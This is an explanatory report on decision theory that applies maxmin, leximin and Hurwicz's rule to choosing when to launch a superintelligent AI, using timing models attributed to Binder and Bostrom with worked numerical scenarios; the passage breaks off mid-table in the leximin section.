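# Choosing when to risk a catastrophe if every date has a doomed scenario: maxmin, leximin and Hurwicz's alpha

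## What is the timing choice, and which decision rules are applied to it?

The timing choice is a problem in decision theory and in the study of existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A society expects to make a technological transition that could end in catastrophe but would, if it went well, remove most other dangers. The usual example is the launch of a superintelligent AI, a system far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Each year of safety research makes the launch less hazardous, but in the meantime the society stays exposed to wars, engineered diseases and other dangers that the new technology might have prevented. The society must choose the launch date T, measured in years from now.

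If the size of each danger were known, the society could use calculus to find the best date. The sizes are unknown, but decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without probabilities. The best known, maxmin, picks the option whose worst case is least bad. It cannot rank the dates when some scenario ends in disaster at every date, because the worst case is then the same whatever the society does. Leximin and Hurwicz's rule are two possible remedies.

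### State risk and step risk

A state risk comes from remaining in a certain condition, and it grows with the time spent there. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives the example of an asteroid. If nobody can deflect it, a collision by 2030 is more probable than a collision by 2029 because there is one more year in which it can happen. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving into a new condition, and it generally does not depend on how long the move takes. The entry traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), though some mentions predate it. There is always a reason to end a state risk early, but whether to take a step risk sooner or later depends on whether the step becomes safer with time.

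Launching a superintelligent AI is a step risk in this sense. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), total risk jumps when the first such system appears and then probably stops rising, because either the catastrophe has happened or the system is aligned (it pursues goals that are good for people) and powerful enough to prevent other catastrophes. Delaying the launch by a year makes the jump smaller, since researchers have more time to work on alignment, but it also adds a year of exposure to the catastrophes that an aligned system would have prevented.

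The essay puts rough numbers on this trade-off. Its guess is that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50% chance of catastrophe, and that alignment work lowers that chance by about one percentage point a year. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk per century at 1 in 10,000 for all natural causes together, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 1,000 for climate change. Natural risk is then 0.0001% a year, about ten thousand times smaller than the assumed yearly gain from safety work, so waiting is much safer. Building sooner becomes safer only if the other dangers add more than about 1% a year. The essay looks for dangers of that size among future technologies such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology. These are step risks too, but a society that postpones AI has to face them without its help, so they still count against waiting.

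Researchers disagree about how much risk waiting carries. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a commentary on Bostrom's 2014 book, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low relative to the step risk from AI. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner dispute models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. They argue that once any risky technology exists, further development can lower the risk, either by bringing technical solutions sooner or by making people rich enough to want to pay for safety. Their argument is about technological growth in general and does not give a launch date for a single system. But it is a reason not to set the background hazard to zero, and it suggests that the hazard may depend on the pace of development, which the simplest timing models leave out.

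### The chance of a secured future

In the simplest model, the only thing of value is the chance that humanity survives both the wait before the transition and the transition itself. The background hazard h is the yearly rate of catastrophe from other causes while the society postpones the transition. The chance that the transition itself ends in catastrophe is p if it is launched today, and this risk falls at the rate r as safety work proceeds.

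Take the wait first. With a constant hazard, the chance S of still being there shrinks in every short interval in proportion to what is left of it, dS/dT = −hS, and the solution is S(T) = e^(−hT). At h = 0.002, or 0.2% a year, the chance of reaching year 10 is 0.98. Then comes the launch. By date T the transition risk has come down to q = p e^(−rT), so the launch succeeds with probability 1 − p e^(−rT). A secured future requires surviving the wait and then surviving the launch, and the two probabilities multiply:

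V(T) = e^(−hT)(1 − p e^(−rT))

The first factor falls as T grows and the second rises. To find the best date, take the logarithm of V and differentiate. The first factor contributes −h. The second contributes rq/(1 − q), which is the proportional rate at which the chance of a successful launch is improving. As long as that rate exceeds h, another year of waiting raises V. Since q keeps falling, the rate keeps falling too, and V reaches its single peak where rq/(1 − q) = h. Solving for the remaining transition risk gives

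q = h/(h + r)

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits this minimalist model to Binder (2021) and likewise describes its optimum as the point where the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

A planner who accepts h = 0.1% and r = 10% a year launches as soon as the transition risk falls to the threshold of 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. The starting risk p affects only the time needed to reach the threshold, which is T = (1/r) ln(p(h + r)/h). The wait is 39 years if p = 0.5 and 23 years if p = 0.1. If p is already below the threshold, the best date is today.

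In Binder's model, a society that never launches is sure to perish eventually as long as h stays above zero, so any launch with some chance of success is better than never launching. The best date is also very sensitive to the inputs. Raising h from 0.1% to 1% a year raises the threshold to 9% and, starting from p = 0.5, shortens the wait from 39 years to 17. If h stays at 0.1% but safety work goes ten times more slowly, the wait becomes 170 years. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* treats an estimate of the rate of safety progress as acceptable if it is within one order of magnitude of the truth. That may be accurate enough to judge whether a delay helps at all, but not to choose a date.

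### Counting the life-years of people now alive

V gives no weight to the people who die of ordinary causes during the wait. Bostrom builds his own model around them. He takes what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist, and he leaves the interests of possible future generations to later work. In place of the catastrophe hazard h he puts the ordinary death rate m0 = 1/40 a year, which corresponds to 40 remaining years of life for the average person. A successful launch would bring advanced medicine and lower the rate to m1 = 1/1400, roughly the mortality of a healthy 20-year-old, held constant. The expected remaining life-years are then

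E(T) = (1 − e^(−m0 T))/m0 + e^(−m0 T)(1 − p e^(−rT))/m1

The first term is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years.

Differentiating as before gives an optimum at q = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). For r = 10% a year that is 19%, compared with Binder's threshold of 1%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 50% falls to a little over nine years. With h at 0.1%, launching after nine years gives a 0.80 chance of a secured future and about 900 expected life-years per person, while launching after 39 years gives 0.95 and about 545. Two planners who agree on every fact about AI could therefore choose dates thirty years apart because they value different things. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, Bostrom finds that launching raises life expectancy as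 long as the risk of universal death is below 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives more expected years than a certain 40.

His result depends on the person-affecting premise, and he acknowledges that existing people may also care about future generations, which E(T) leaves out. He also treats the launch as a single event and T as a free choice. He expects the analysis to carry over to more gradual deployments. He is more guarded about treating T as a free choice, because nobody fully controls the date and a badly executed pause could do more harm than good.

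Bostrom extends the model in several ways, including discounting of the future, better quality of life after the launch and changing rates of safety progress. In every version he maximises expected value and uses none of the rules tested here (maxmin, leximin, maximax and Hurwicz's rule). Even when he supposes that the initial risk is unknown, he assigns equal probability to seven possible levels, from 1% to 99%, and computes the best policy from those probabilities.

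### Scenarios without probabilities

A more sceptical planner refuses that last step because the evidence on p, r and h is weak. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* cites a 2014 survey in which experts gave human-level AI an 18% chance, on average, of causing an existential catastrophe, and another survey in which the median expert gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance. The essay's own estimate is that the risk without any alignment work could be 90% or more. Ord puts the risk from unaligned AI at 10% over the century, after allowing for serious efforts to reduce the danger. In Bostrom's account of their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of a global ban, regard the arrival of superintelligence as almost certain doom, although they seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay. These estimates differ partly because they are for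 somewhat different questions. The rest of the spread comes from disagreement about arguments, and there is no record of past launches that could settle it.

So the planner writes down the combinations of h, p and r that she cannot rule out. Each combination is a scenario, and she assigns no probability to any of them. This differs from treating them all as equally likely. Equal weights are still probabilities: Bostrom's seven levels average out to an initial risk of exactly 50%, a definite claim about the world. Equal weights also depend on how the planner happens to draw up the list, since splitting one scenario into two near-copies would double its influence. Without weights, a launch date no longer has one value. It has a row of values, one for each scenario, and the planner needs a rule for ranking the rows. Four such rules matter here:

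- Maxmin, also spelled maximin, chooses the option whose worst-case value is highest.
- Leximin is maxmin with ties broken by the second-worst value, then by the third-worst, and so on.
- Maximax chooses the option whose best-case value is highest.
- Hurwicz's rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, scores each option as alpha times its worst value plus (1 − alpha) times its best value, and chooses the highest score.

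In this report, alpha is the weight, between 0 and 1, that Hurwicz's rule gives to the worst case. The rule is the same as maxmin when alpha is 1 and the same as maximax when alpha is 0. Some writers use alpha for the weight on the best case instead, so their figures need converting. No published work appears to apply leximin or Hurwicz's rule to launch dates, so results for them require new calculations on published models. Binder's V suits these calculations better than the life-years formula because it runs from 0 to 1 and a certain catastrophe scores exactly 0.

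### A running example

Suppose that a society can launch now or after 10, 25 or 50 years, and that its planner cannot rule out any of four scenarios. In Unsolvable, the launch is fatal whenever it happens, however much research precedes it. This is bleaker than the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who think a long enough delay might still do some good. In Hard, a launch today would almost certainly fail, but safety work halves the risk about every 14 years and the world is otherwise fairly safe. In Fragile, the rest of the world is more dangerous than the AI. The background hazard is 3% a year, so the chance of surviving another 50 years without a launch is only 22%. In Easy, the transition risk starts at 2% and soon becomes negligible.

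| Scenario | h | p | r | V(0) | V(10) | V(25) | V(50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable | any | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 0.002 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.445 | 0.706 | 0.838 |
| Fragile | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.700 | 0.606 | 0.432 | 0.218 |
| Easy | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.980 | 0.973 | 0.950 | 0.905 |

The entry for Hard at 25 years is the chance of surviving the wait multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds. The chance of surviving the wait is e^(−0.002 × 25) = e^(−0.05) = 0.951. The transition risk falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × e^(−0.05 × 25) = 0.9 × 0.2865 = 0.258, so the launch has a 0.742 chance of success. The entry is therefore 0.951 × 0.742 = 0.706. In Unsolvable, the launch's chance of success is 1 − 1 = 0 at every date, so the entry is 0 whatever the background hazard.

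The parameters are illustrative, and some are high. A hazard of 0.2% a year amounts to 18% per century, and the 3% in Fragile amounts to 95%, far above anything Ord attributes to asteroids, nuclear war or the climate. Fragile represents a world in which many people can obtain some new weapon, perhaps an engineered pathogen. It belongs among the scenarios if the planner cannot rule it out, whether or not it is likely.

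She has to choose one date for all four scenarios. If she knew which scenario was true, Binder's formula would give her the best date. In Hard, that date is 63 years away, beyond the end of her list, though it is only about 0.01 better than launching in 50 years. In Fragile, the transition risk is already below the threshold h/(h + r), which is 37.5%, so she should launch today. In Easy, the best date is about ten weeks from now. In Unsolvable, all dates are equally good.

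Probabilities would settle the choice, though not robustly. If she held Hard, Fragile and Easy to be equally likely, expected value would favour 25 years. If Fragile were twice as likely as each of the other two, it would favour 10 years, and if Hard were twice as likely instead, it would favour 50, by about 0.001 over 25. She has no good way to defend these weights, yet changing them by a factor of two moves the recommendation across most of the range. The probability of Unsolvable doesn't affect the ranking by expected value unless that scenario is certain, because it adds zero to every date. Under maxmin, Unsolvable is the only scenario that counts, and it gives all four dates the same worst case.

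## Why does maxmin fail to rank the dates?

Maxmin can rank the launch dates only if their worst-case values differ. If these values are equal or nearly equal, the worst case is degenerate, and maxmin either leaves the choice open or settles it by a difference that hardly anyone would care about. With Binder's formula, V(T) = e^(−hT)(1 − p e^(−rT)), this can happen in three ways: one scenario dooms every date, different scenarios doom different dates, or one scenario comes so close to dooming every date that the worst-case values barely differ.

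### One scenario dooms every date

If the hazard is finite, the chance of surviving a finite wait is always above zero. V can therefore be zero only if the launch is certain to fail, which means that p e^(−rT) = 1. This holds for a launch today if p = 1, but for a later launch it also requires r = 0, because any safety progress would have brought the risk below 1 by then. So a single scenario dooms every date only if, as in Unsolvable, a launch today is certain to fail and safety work does nothing to reduce the risk.

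If the planner could strike Unsolvable from her list, the minima would no longer all be 0. They would be 0.100 for launching now, 0.445 for 10 years, 0.432 for 25 and 0.218 for 50, so maxmin would choose 10 years. If she could also pick any date, maxmin would choose one a little before year 15, when the rising value in Hard and the falling value in Fragile are both 0.55.

A scenario that has the same value at every date caps each date's minimum at that value. Suppose that the planner adds a scenario worth 0.3 whenever the launch happens. The minima for 10 and 25 years both drop to 0.3 and tie, while those for launching now and in 50 years stay at 0.100 and 0.218. As the added scenario's value falls, more dates tie, and at 0 they all do.

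The tie also includes options that are worse than launching now in some scenarios and better in none. Suppose the society postpones the launch for ten years and does no safety work in the meantime. The transition risk stays at p, so the delay only adds exposure to other dangers. Compared with launching now, it lowers the value from 0.100 to 0.098 in Hard, from 0.700 to 0.519 in Fragile, and from 0.980 to 0.961 in Easy. In Unsolvable the value is 0 either way. Maxmin still permits the delay, because the delay's worst case is no worse than that of any other option.

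Launching now weakly dominates the idle delay, meaning that it is at least as good in every scenario and better in some. In *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, Manski (2008) observes that maxmin can select a dominated option when that option is inferior only in scenarios that are not the worst ones. He proposes discarding dominated options first, then applying maxmin or any other rule to the rest. If every date is open, this removes the idle delay and every launch date after year 63, since V falls in Hard, Fragile and Easy after that year. Between now and year 63, each postponement helps in Hard and hurts in Fragile, so no date dominates another, and maxmin still ties them all.

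Manski would not count the remaining tie as a failure. He holds that the only advice everyone should accept for choosing without probabilities is to avoid dominated options, and he regards choosing any undominated option as rational. This position is coherent, but a society using it to decide when to launch would learn only that it should launch at some point in the next 63 years.

Unlike maxmin, expected value still ranks the dates when Unsolvable is included. With equal weights on Hard, Fragile and Easy, the four dates score 0.593, 0.675, 0.696 and 0.653. With a weight of one quarter on each of the four scenarios, the scores fall to 0.445, 0.506, 0.522 and 0.490, but their order stays the same. This illustrates the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage built into his theory of rational choice. If two options have the same outcome in some circumstance, the preference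 between them should not depend on what that outcome is. Maxmin violates the principle because it ranks 10 years above 50 when the planner leaves Unsolvable out but ranks them equally when she includes it, even though both dates have the same outcome in that scenario.

How much this violation counts against maxmin is disputed. Manski rejects such consistency axioms as a standard for decisions because they compare what a person would do in several hypothetical problems, while she wants to do well in the problem she actually has. On his view, the planner need not care how she would rank the dates if her list of scenarios were different.

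She can also reach this conclusion without a hypothetical list. The date affects V only if Unsolvable is false, in which case only the other three scenarios are relevant. So she loses nothing by choosing as if Unsolvable were false. This reasoning needs no probability for Unsolvable, but it doesn't tell her how to choose among the dates once she has set that scenario aside. A firm believer in maxmin can still object that she should prepare for the worst scenario on the list, although no preparation would help in Unsolvable.

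### Different scenarios doom different dates

The worst case can also be nearly hopeless on every date even when no single scenario is hopeless throughout. In a slow scenario, a launch today would certainfly fail, safety work lowers the risk by only 0.01% a year, and the society faces no other danger, so the chance of a secured future after waiting T years is 1 − e^(−0.0001T). In a hazardous scenario, the launch is perfectly safe on any date but the yearly hazard is 10%, so the chance is e^(−0.1T). Early dates are nearly hopeless in the slow scenario, and late dates are nearly hopeless in the hazardous one.

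The worst-case chance of a secured future is highest at about 52 years, where the rising curve crosses the falling one and both scenarios give 0.5%. Maxmin therefore does rank the dates here, and it puts year 52 first. But a launch after 10 years would have a 37% chance in the hazardous scenario and a 0.1% chance in the slow one. By waiting until year 52, the society gives up more than 36 percentage points in the hazardous scenario to gain only 0.4 in the slow one.

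These numbers are extreme. At the slow rate the risk would take about 6,900 years to halve, and at the other extreme a society would have about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a century. What makes the guarantee so small is the ratio between the two rates, however, and not the particular numbers. Write s for the rate of safety progress in the slow scenario, h for the hazard in the hazardous one, and G for the guarantee, the common value at the crossing. The falling curve gives e^(−hT) = G, so T = ln(1/G)/h. The rising curve gives 1 − e^(−sT) = G, and hence e^(−sT) = 1 − G. Raising both sides of that last equation to the power h/s turns the left side into e^(−hT), which is G again. The result is

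G = (1 − G)^(h/s)

The date no longer appears in the equation, so G depends only on the ratio of the hazard to the rate of safety progress. For any fixed G between 0 and 1, the right-hand side shrinks as the ratio grows, so G must fall for the equation to hold. A large enough ratio brings G, the planner's guarantee, below any positive level. With h held at 10% a year, the solutions are as follows.

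| Hazard divided by safety rate (h/s) | Date chosen by maxmin | Guarantee G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 years | 50% |
| 10 | 18 years | 16.5% |
| 100 | 34 years | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 52 years | 0.5% |

If both rates were ten times lower, the guarantees would be the same and the dates ten times later.

In the top row maxmin gives sensible advice. Safety work and outside danger proceed at the same pace, and waiting seven years secures an even chance in both scenarios. The advice becomes less useful as the planner's ignorance widens and she can exclude neither very slow safety progress nor a very high hazard. Adding Hard, Fragile and Easy to the two extreme scenarios would not change the chosen date, because none of the three is ever the worst. If the planner can set no upper limit on the hazard, maxmin cannot rank the dates at all. Any wait, however short, is then almost certain to be fatal in some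 scenario on her list, and launching today is fatal in the slow scenario. No date therefore guarantees a positive chance, even though every scenario has at least one date that is not doomed.

### One scenario nearly dooms every date

An exact tie requires p = 1 and r = 0, and a planner may think that nobody could be so sure of failure. Suppose she replaces Unsolvable with Nearly Unsolvable. A launch today is still certain to fail (p = 1) and the background hazard is 0.2% a year, as in Hard and Easy, but safety work now makes progress at a rate of 0.05% a year. The four dates are worth 0, 0.0049, 0.0118 and 0.0223 in this scenario. Each value is the lowest that its date gets in any scenario, so Nearly Unsolvable alone decides the ranking, and maxmin chooses 50 years.

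If any date is allowed, maxmin selects an even later one, at about 106 years, when the rising value in Nearly Unsolvable meets the falling value in Fragile at 0.042. Without Nearly Unsolvable, it would select a date at about 15 years. The extra 91 years raise the chance of a secured future by 3.4 percentage points in Nearly Unsolvable, but lower it by 51 points in Fragile and 16 in Easy. They also raise it by 25 points in Hard, but launching at year 63, when the chance in Hard peaks, would raise it more.

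The recommended date depends heavily on how close the bleakest scenario is to being unsolvable. The following table varies only that scenario's rate of safety progress, keeping its p = 1 and h = 0.002 and leaving Hard, Fragile and Easy on the list.

| Safety progress in the bleakest scenario | Date chosen by maxmin | Guaranteed chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 16 years | 53% |
| 0.5% a year | 52 years | 21% |
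| 0.05% a year | 106 years | 4.2% |
| 0.005% a year | 170 years | 0.6% |
| 0 | no recommendation | 0 |

As the rate of safety progress in the bleakest scenario falls towards zero, under maxmin the society waits longer for a smaller guarantee. The recommended date approaches 500 years, which is the best date in the bleakest scenario itself when progress is minute. At exactly zero, there is no recommendation. If two planners' lists of scenarios differ only in whether that rate is zero or one part in a billion, only one of them gets a recommendation, even though no evidence could tell the two cases apart.

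Small changes to the bleakest scenario can also reverse maxmin's advice. Suppose that safety work achieves nothing in that scenario, but a launch has one chance in a thousand of going well on any date. The value of launching is then 0.001 today and declines slowly as the background hazard accumulates, to 0.0009 after 50 years. Under maxmin, the best choice is now to launch immediately, even though waiting 50 years would lower the value by only 0.0001. If the scenario instead offers a slight hope from future research, the best choice is to wait a century. For most purposes, a planner would treat both scenarios as hopeless.

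### The tie depends on what is counted

V counts only the chance of a secured future, so in Unsolvable it is the same whether humanity dies today or in 50 years. The life-years formula in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does count the time before the launch. In Unsolvable nobody survives the launch, so the formula reduces to its first term, 40(1 − e^(−T/40)). People now alive can then expect 0 further years if the launch happens today, 8.8 if it happens in 10 years, 18.6 in 25, 28.5 in 50, and 40 if it never happens. No other scenario gives a lower figure for any date, so maxmin ranks the options by these figures and puts never launching first.

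Bostrom's formula applies one death rate to all scenarios and leaves out catastrophes other than a failed launch. Including other catastrophes does not make launching the better choice. If Unsolvable also has the 3% yearly hazard of Fragile, never launching is worth 18 years instead of 40, but every launch date is worth less than that. A small improvement in the prospects for safety work, however, changes the result. If safety work progresses at the rate in Nearly Unsolvable, launching after about 98 years has the best worst case, worth 42.3 years per person against 40 for never launching. Under maxmin, the society should then build the dangerous system for a gain of 2.3 years.

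In Bostrom's model, too, never launching is best in a corner case where the initial risk is extremely high and safety work makes negligible progress. He gets this result by maximising expected life-years for someone who accepts both assumptions. Under maxmin, however, the corner case determines the choice for everyone who cannot exclude it, whatever happens in the other scenarios.

*Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses an example with the same structure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and the authorities can add iron acetate to it or do nothing. Some scientists think the treatment would save the lake, others think the lake will recover by itself, and a third group thinks it will die in any case. The treatment would also harm the animals that drink from the lake. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to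 the animals as −5, treatment has a worst case of −17 and doing nothing has a worst case of −12, so maxmin favours doing nothing. The third group's opinion determines this result, because if the lake will die in any case, the treatment's only effect is to harm the animals. If the authorities ignored the animals, both worst cases would be −12 and the two options would tie under maxmin.

Hansson accepts this result because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst outcome, and a dead lake together with sick animals is worse than a dead lake alone. The same reasoning is harder to defend for the launch decision. In Unsolvable, the society can still affect only the years before the launch, so those years alone determine the policy, as the animals' health does in the lake example. Maxmin would also rule out further safety research, as it does the iron acetate, because the research uses resources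 that people could have enjoyed and achieves nothing in Unsolvable.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, uses this kind of consequence to reject maxmin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero. For example, a vacuum phase transition, a change in the physical state of space, might have begun in a distant galaxy a billion years ago and could destroy the Earth at any moment without warning. Extinction is therefore the worst case of every action, so maxmin favours whichever action brings the most benefit if the end is near. This implies that everyone should start partying as if there were no tomorrow, which Bostrom calls implausible. He notes that the objection does not necessarily apply to the principle of the same name in welfare economics, which gives priority to the worst-off classes of society.

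His argument and the tie in V both start from the fact that some catastrophe is possible whatever anyone does. They reach different conclusions because they count different things as valuable. If only the long-term future has value, all the options are equally bad in the worst case, so maxmin can't rank them. If present enjoyment also has value, it alone decides the ranking. A planner using maxmin therefore chooses the party if she counts today's pleasures, and the permanent ban if she counts the remaining years of people now alive.

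Bostrom mentions that some theories of value include states much worse than nonexistence, though he does not pursue them. Suppose that a failed launch leads to such a state, with a value of −1, while other catastrophes kill everyone and count as 0. In Unsolvable, a launch at T then has an expected value of −e^(−hT), which is −1 today, about −0.9 after 50 years at a hazard of 0.2%, and 0 if humanity never launches. Maxmin again favours never launching, this time because extinction from another cause is better than the result of a failed launch.

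Bostrom replaces maxmin with a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Within a single scenario, V is very close to that probability. But maxipok needs one overall probability for each date, and the planner must say how likely each scenario is to compute it. Bostrom uses "probability" to mean roughly the degree of belief an ideally reasonable observer would have on the current evidence. A planner who thinks the evidence supports no such number cannot use maxipok.

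### Would its defenders use maxmin here?

The philosophers who defend maxmin recommend it only for some choices. John Rawls, who relied on it in his theory of justice, thought it reasonable only under three conditions: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, she cares little for anything she might gain above the minimum that maxmin secures, and the options that maxmin rejects could lead to outcomes she can hardly accept. In 2006 the environmental philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions and added a fourth, that the threats should be realistic.

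Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without probabilities, it makes sense to take the second option, because the chooser gives up at most $100 and avoids any risk of being shot. The example is persuasive because a slap is an acceptable worst case. Rawls's conditions imply that the guaranteed minimum must be acceptable, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. In the launch problem, every option has a worst case equivalent to the bullet when measured by V. Even never launching scores 0 in Binder's model.

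The condition that the chooser care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum fails too. A planner whose guaranteed minimum is a zero chance of survival cares a great deal about improving on it, and in Hard the chance of survival ranges from 10% for a launch today to 84% for one in 50 years. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets indifference to gains as incommensurability, meaning that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. That reading gives a reason to make any sacrifice that would help avoid extinction, but in Unsolvable no sacrifice would help. Only the absence of reliable probabilities clearly holds, and Rawls did not think that was enough by itself to justify maxmin.

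A defender of maxmin could make a better case by counting life-years. Never launching then guarantees each person about 40 more years, enough for an ordinary lifespan. That minimum is acceptable, whereas every launch date risks the unacceptable outcome of killing everyone. The argument then depends on whether people care little about gains above the minimum, and on Bostrom's assumptions a successful launch offers 1,400 years instead of 40. Someone who thinks a normal lifespan is enough may decline the gamble and fit Rawls's description exactly. The description does not fit people who see ageing as a disease awaiting a cure. Nor does it fit people who care about future generations, because they would not find it acceptable for a society to never launch and eventually perish.

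The planner might also use Gardiner's requirement of realism to strike Unsolvable from the list. Hopster likewise holds that doom scenarios must pass a minimal test of plausibility before they justify precautions. He notes that Henry Shue calls this an "anti-paranoia requirement", while Carter and Peterson call it a de minimis requirement, after the maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Unsolvable might well fail this test, since it is bleaker than even the view of Yudkowsky and Soares.

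But even after removing the scenario, the planner must decide which of the others are plausible enough to keep. Nearly Unsolvable is harder to dismiss because it is closer to what some informed people believe, and with it on the list maxmin recommends waiting 106 years. Each time she admits a rate of safety progress ten times lower, the recommended wait grows by decades, from 16 years to 52, then to 106 and 170. Drawing the line by probability requires the kind of number she has declined to give, and if she uses scientific judgment instead, that judgment will largely determine the date, which she had expected maxmin to do.

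In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cautiously defends maxmin, including for AI. Knightian uncertainty means that people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Sunstein thinks it is rare but real, and he doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10% or 60%. He also rejects economists' common objection that maxmin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion. That objection assumes that the chooser has probabilities and is ignoring them, but under Knightian uncertainty she has none.

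Even so, Sunstein does not advise regulators to follow maxmin whenever probabilities are missing. He asks how much worse the worst case is under one option than under another, and what society would lose by avoiding it. Eliminating the worst-case scenarios of AI, he points out, would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He finds maxmin most attractive when the worst cases are far apart and the sacrifice is small. But in the launch problem, the worst cases measured by V are equal if Unsolvable is on the list. If Nearly Unsolvable is there instead, they differ by a few hundredths, and the sacrifice is more than nine-tenths of the chance of survival in Fragile. Sunstein does conclude that strong protective measures against an AI catastrophe of unknown probability are reasonable where waiting to learn more would be imprudent, but that advice presupposes that the measures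 work.

He also allows for a middle ground, in which people cannot name a probability but can put limits on it. Suppose the planner in the launch problem is willing to say that Unsolvable has a probability of at most 90%, and she ranks each date by the lowest expected value consistent with that claim. Unsolvable still contributes nothing, but the other scenarios get at least a tenth of the weight, so the four dates rank as they did without Unsolvable and 10 years comes first. For Nearly Unsolvable, with any date allowed, the recommendation depends on the limit. A limit of 90% brings it back to about 15 years, while a limit of 95% leaves it at 106. A planner who can defend the lower limit avoids the problem of the degenerate worst case, but she has to make a claim about probability that a strict sceptic would refuse to make.

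In an earlier essay, *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein argued that strong forms of the precautionary principle offer no guidance because they forbid every course of action, including doing nothing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders reply that he attacks a caricature, since serious versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. That reply is fair for most regulation, but it fails for the launch problem measured by V, where the danger is as severe as possible and equally bad on every date. Maxmin therefore permits every date, which gives the society no more guidance than forbidding them all.

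When options have roughly equal downsides, Sunstein suggests choosing the one with an immeasurably better upside, if there is one. This requires a planner to compare outcomes other than the worst case, but maxmin considers only the worst case.

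## Does leximin repair the ranking?

When the worst cases tie, leximin compares the second-worst cases. The rule comes from political philosophy, where it ranks societies by how their members fare.

### From people to scenarios

Rawls's difference principle permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off members of society. It doesn't rank one society above another if their worst-off members fare equally badly, even if everyone else is better off in one of them. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a lexical extension that breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off, then the third if those also tie, and so on, much as a dictionary orders words by the first letter in which they differ. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, traces the rule to a footnote in Sen's book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970).

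Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, applied leximin to choices without probabilities by treating each scenario as a person and an option's value in that scenario as the person's welfare. Conditions on a fair ranking of societies then become conditions on a ranking of options. A fair ranking ignores people's names, so the ranking of options should ignore how scenarios are labelled. A change that helps someone and harms nobody is an improvement, so an option that is better in some scenario and worse in none should rank higher. A fair ranking also disregards people whom the choice does not affect, so scenarios in which all options have the same value should not matter. Maskin adds that the ranking of two options should not depend on which other options are available, and that it should depend only on the order of outcomes from worst to best,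 not on how much better one is than another. Under a mild technical assumption, only leximin and its optimistic mirror image, which compares the best values first, meet all these conditions. Adding a weak condition of pessimism leaves only leximin.

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls the principle of fairness and the rule for uncertain choices "two very different things", and he defends the principle without relying on the rule. There is good reason to separate them, because all the members of a society exist and the worst-off can complain if others prosper at their expense, whereas only one scenario is true and nobody lives in the others to complain. The case for leximin as a rule for launch dates therefore has to rest on the choices it leads to.

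### Leximin applied to the launch dates

To apply leximin to the running example, the planner sorts each date's four values from lowest to highest, ignoring which scenario each one comes from.

| Launch date | Worst | Second-worst | Third-worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0 | 0.100 | 0.700 | 0.980 |
| 10 years | 0 | 0.445 | 0.606 | 0.973 |
| 25 years | 0 | 0.432 | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| 50 years | 0 | 0.218 | 0.838 | 0.905 |

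The worst values are all zero, so leximin compares the second-worst values and chooses 10 years, which has the highest. If the planner may pick any date, leximin chooses one a little before year 15. Leximin also rejects the idle delay that maxmin permitted, because it never selects a dominated option. This is an improvement on maxmin, since *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, a 2026 paper, reports a consensus among decision theorists that decisions should respect dominance.

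These are the same dates that maxmin chooses once the planner has deleted Unsolvable. If two options have the same value in some scenario, removing that value from both sorted rows does not change which row is higher at the first place where they differ. Every date has the same value in Unsolvable, so leximin ranks the dates as if that scenario had been deleted. Among the remaining scenarios, 10 years has a higher minimum than any other date, so both rules choose it. The earlier argument for setting Unsolvable aside was that the date matters only if that scenario is false, and leximin builds this argument into the rule.

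The two procedures part when a tie remains after the deletion. Fortemps and Pirlot (2004), in *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin*, give an example in which a manager assigns five tasks to five workers and wants the least satisfied worker to be as satisfied as possible. Three of the possible assignments give these levels of satisfaction:

| Assignment | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 4 | Worker 5 |
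|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
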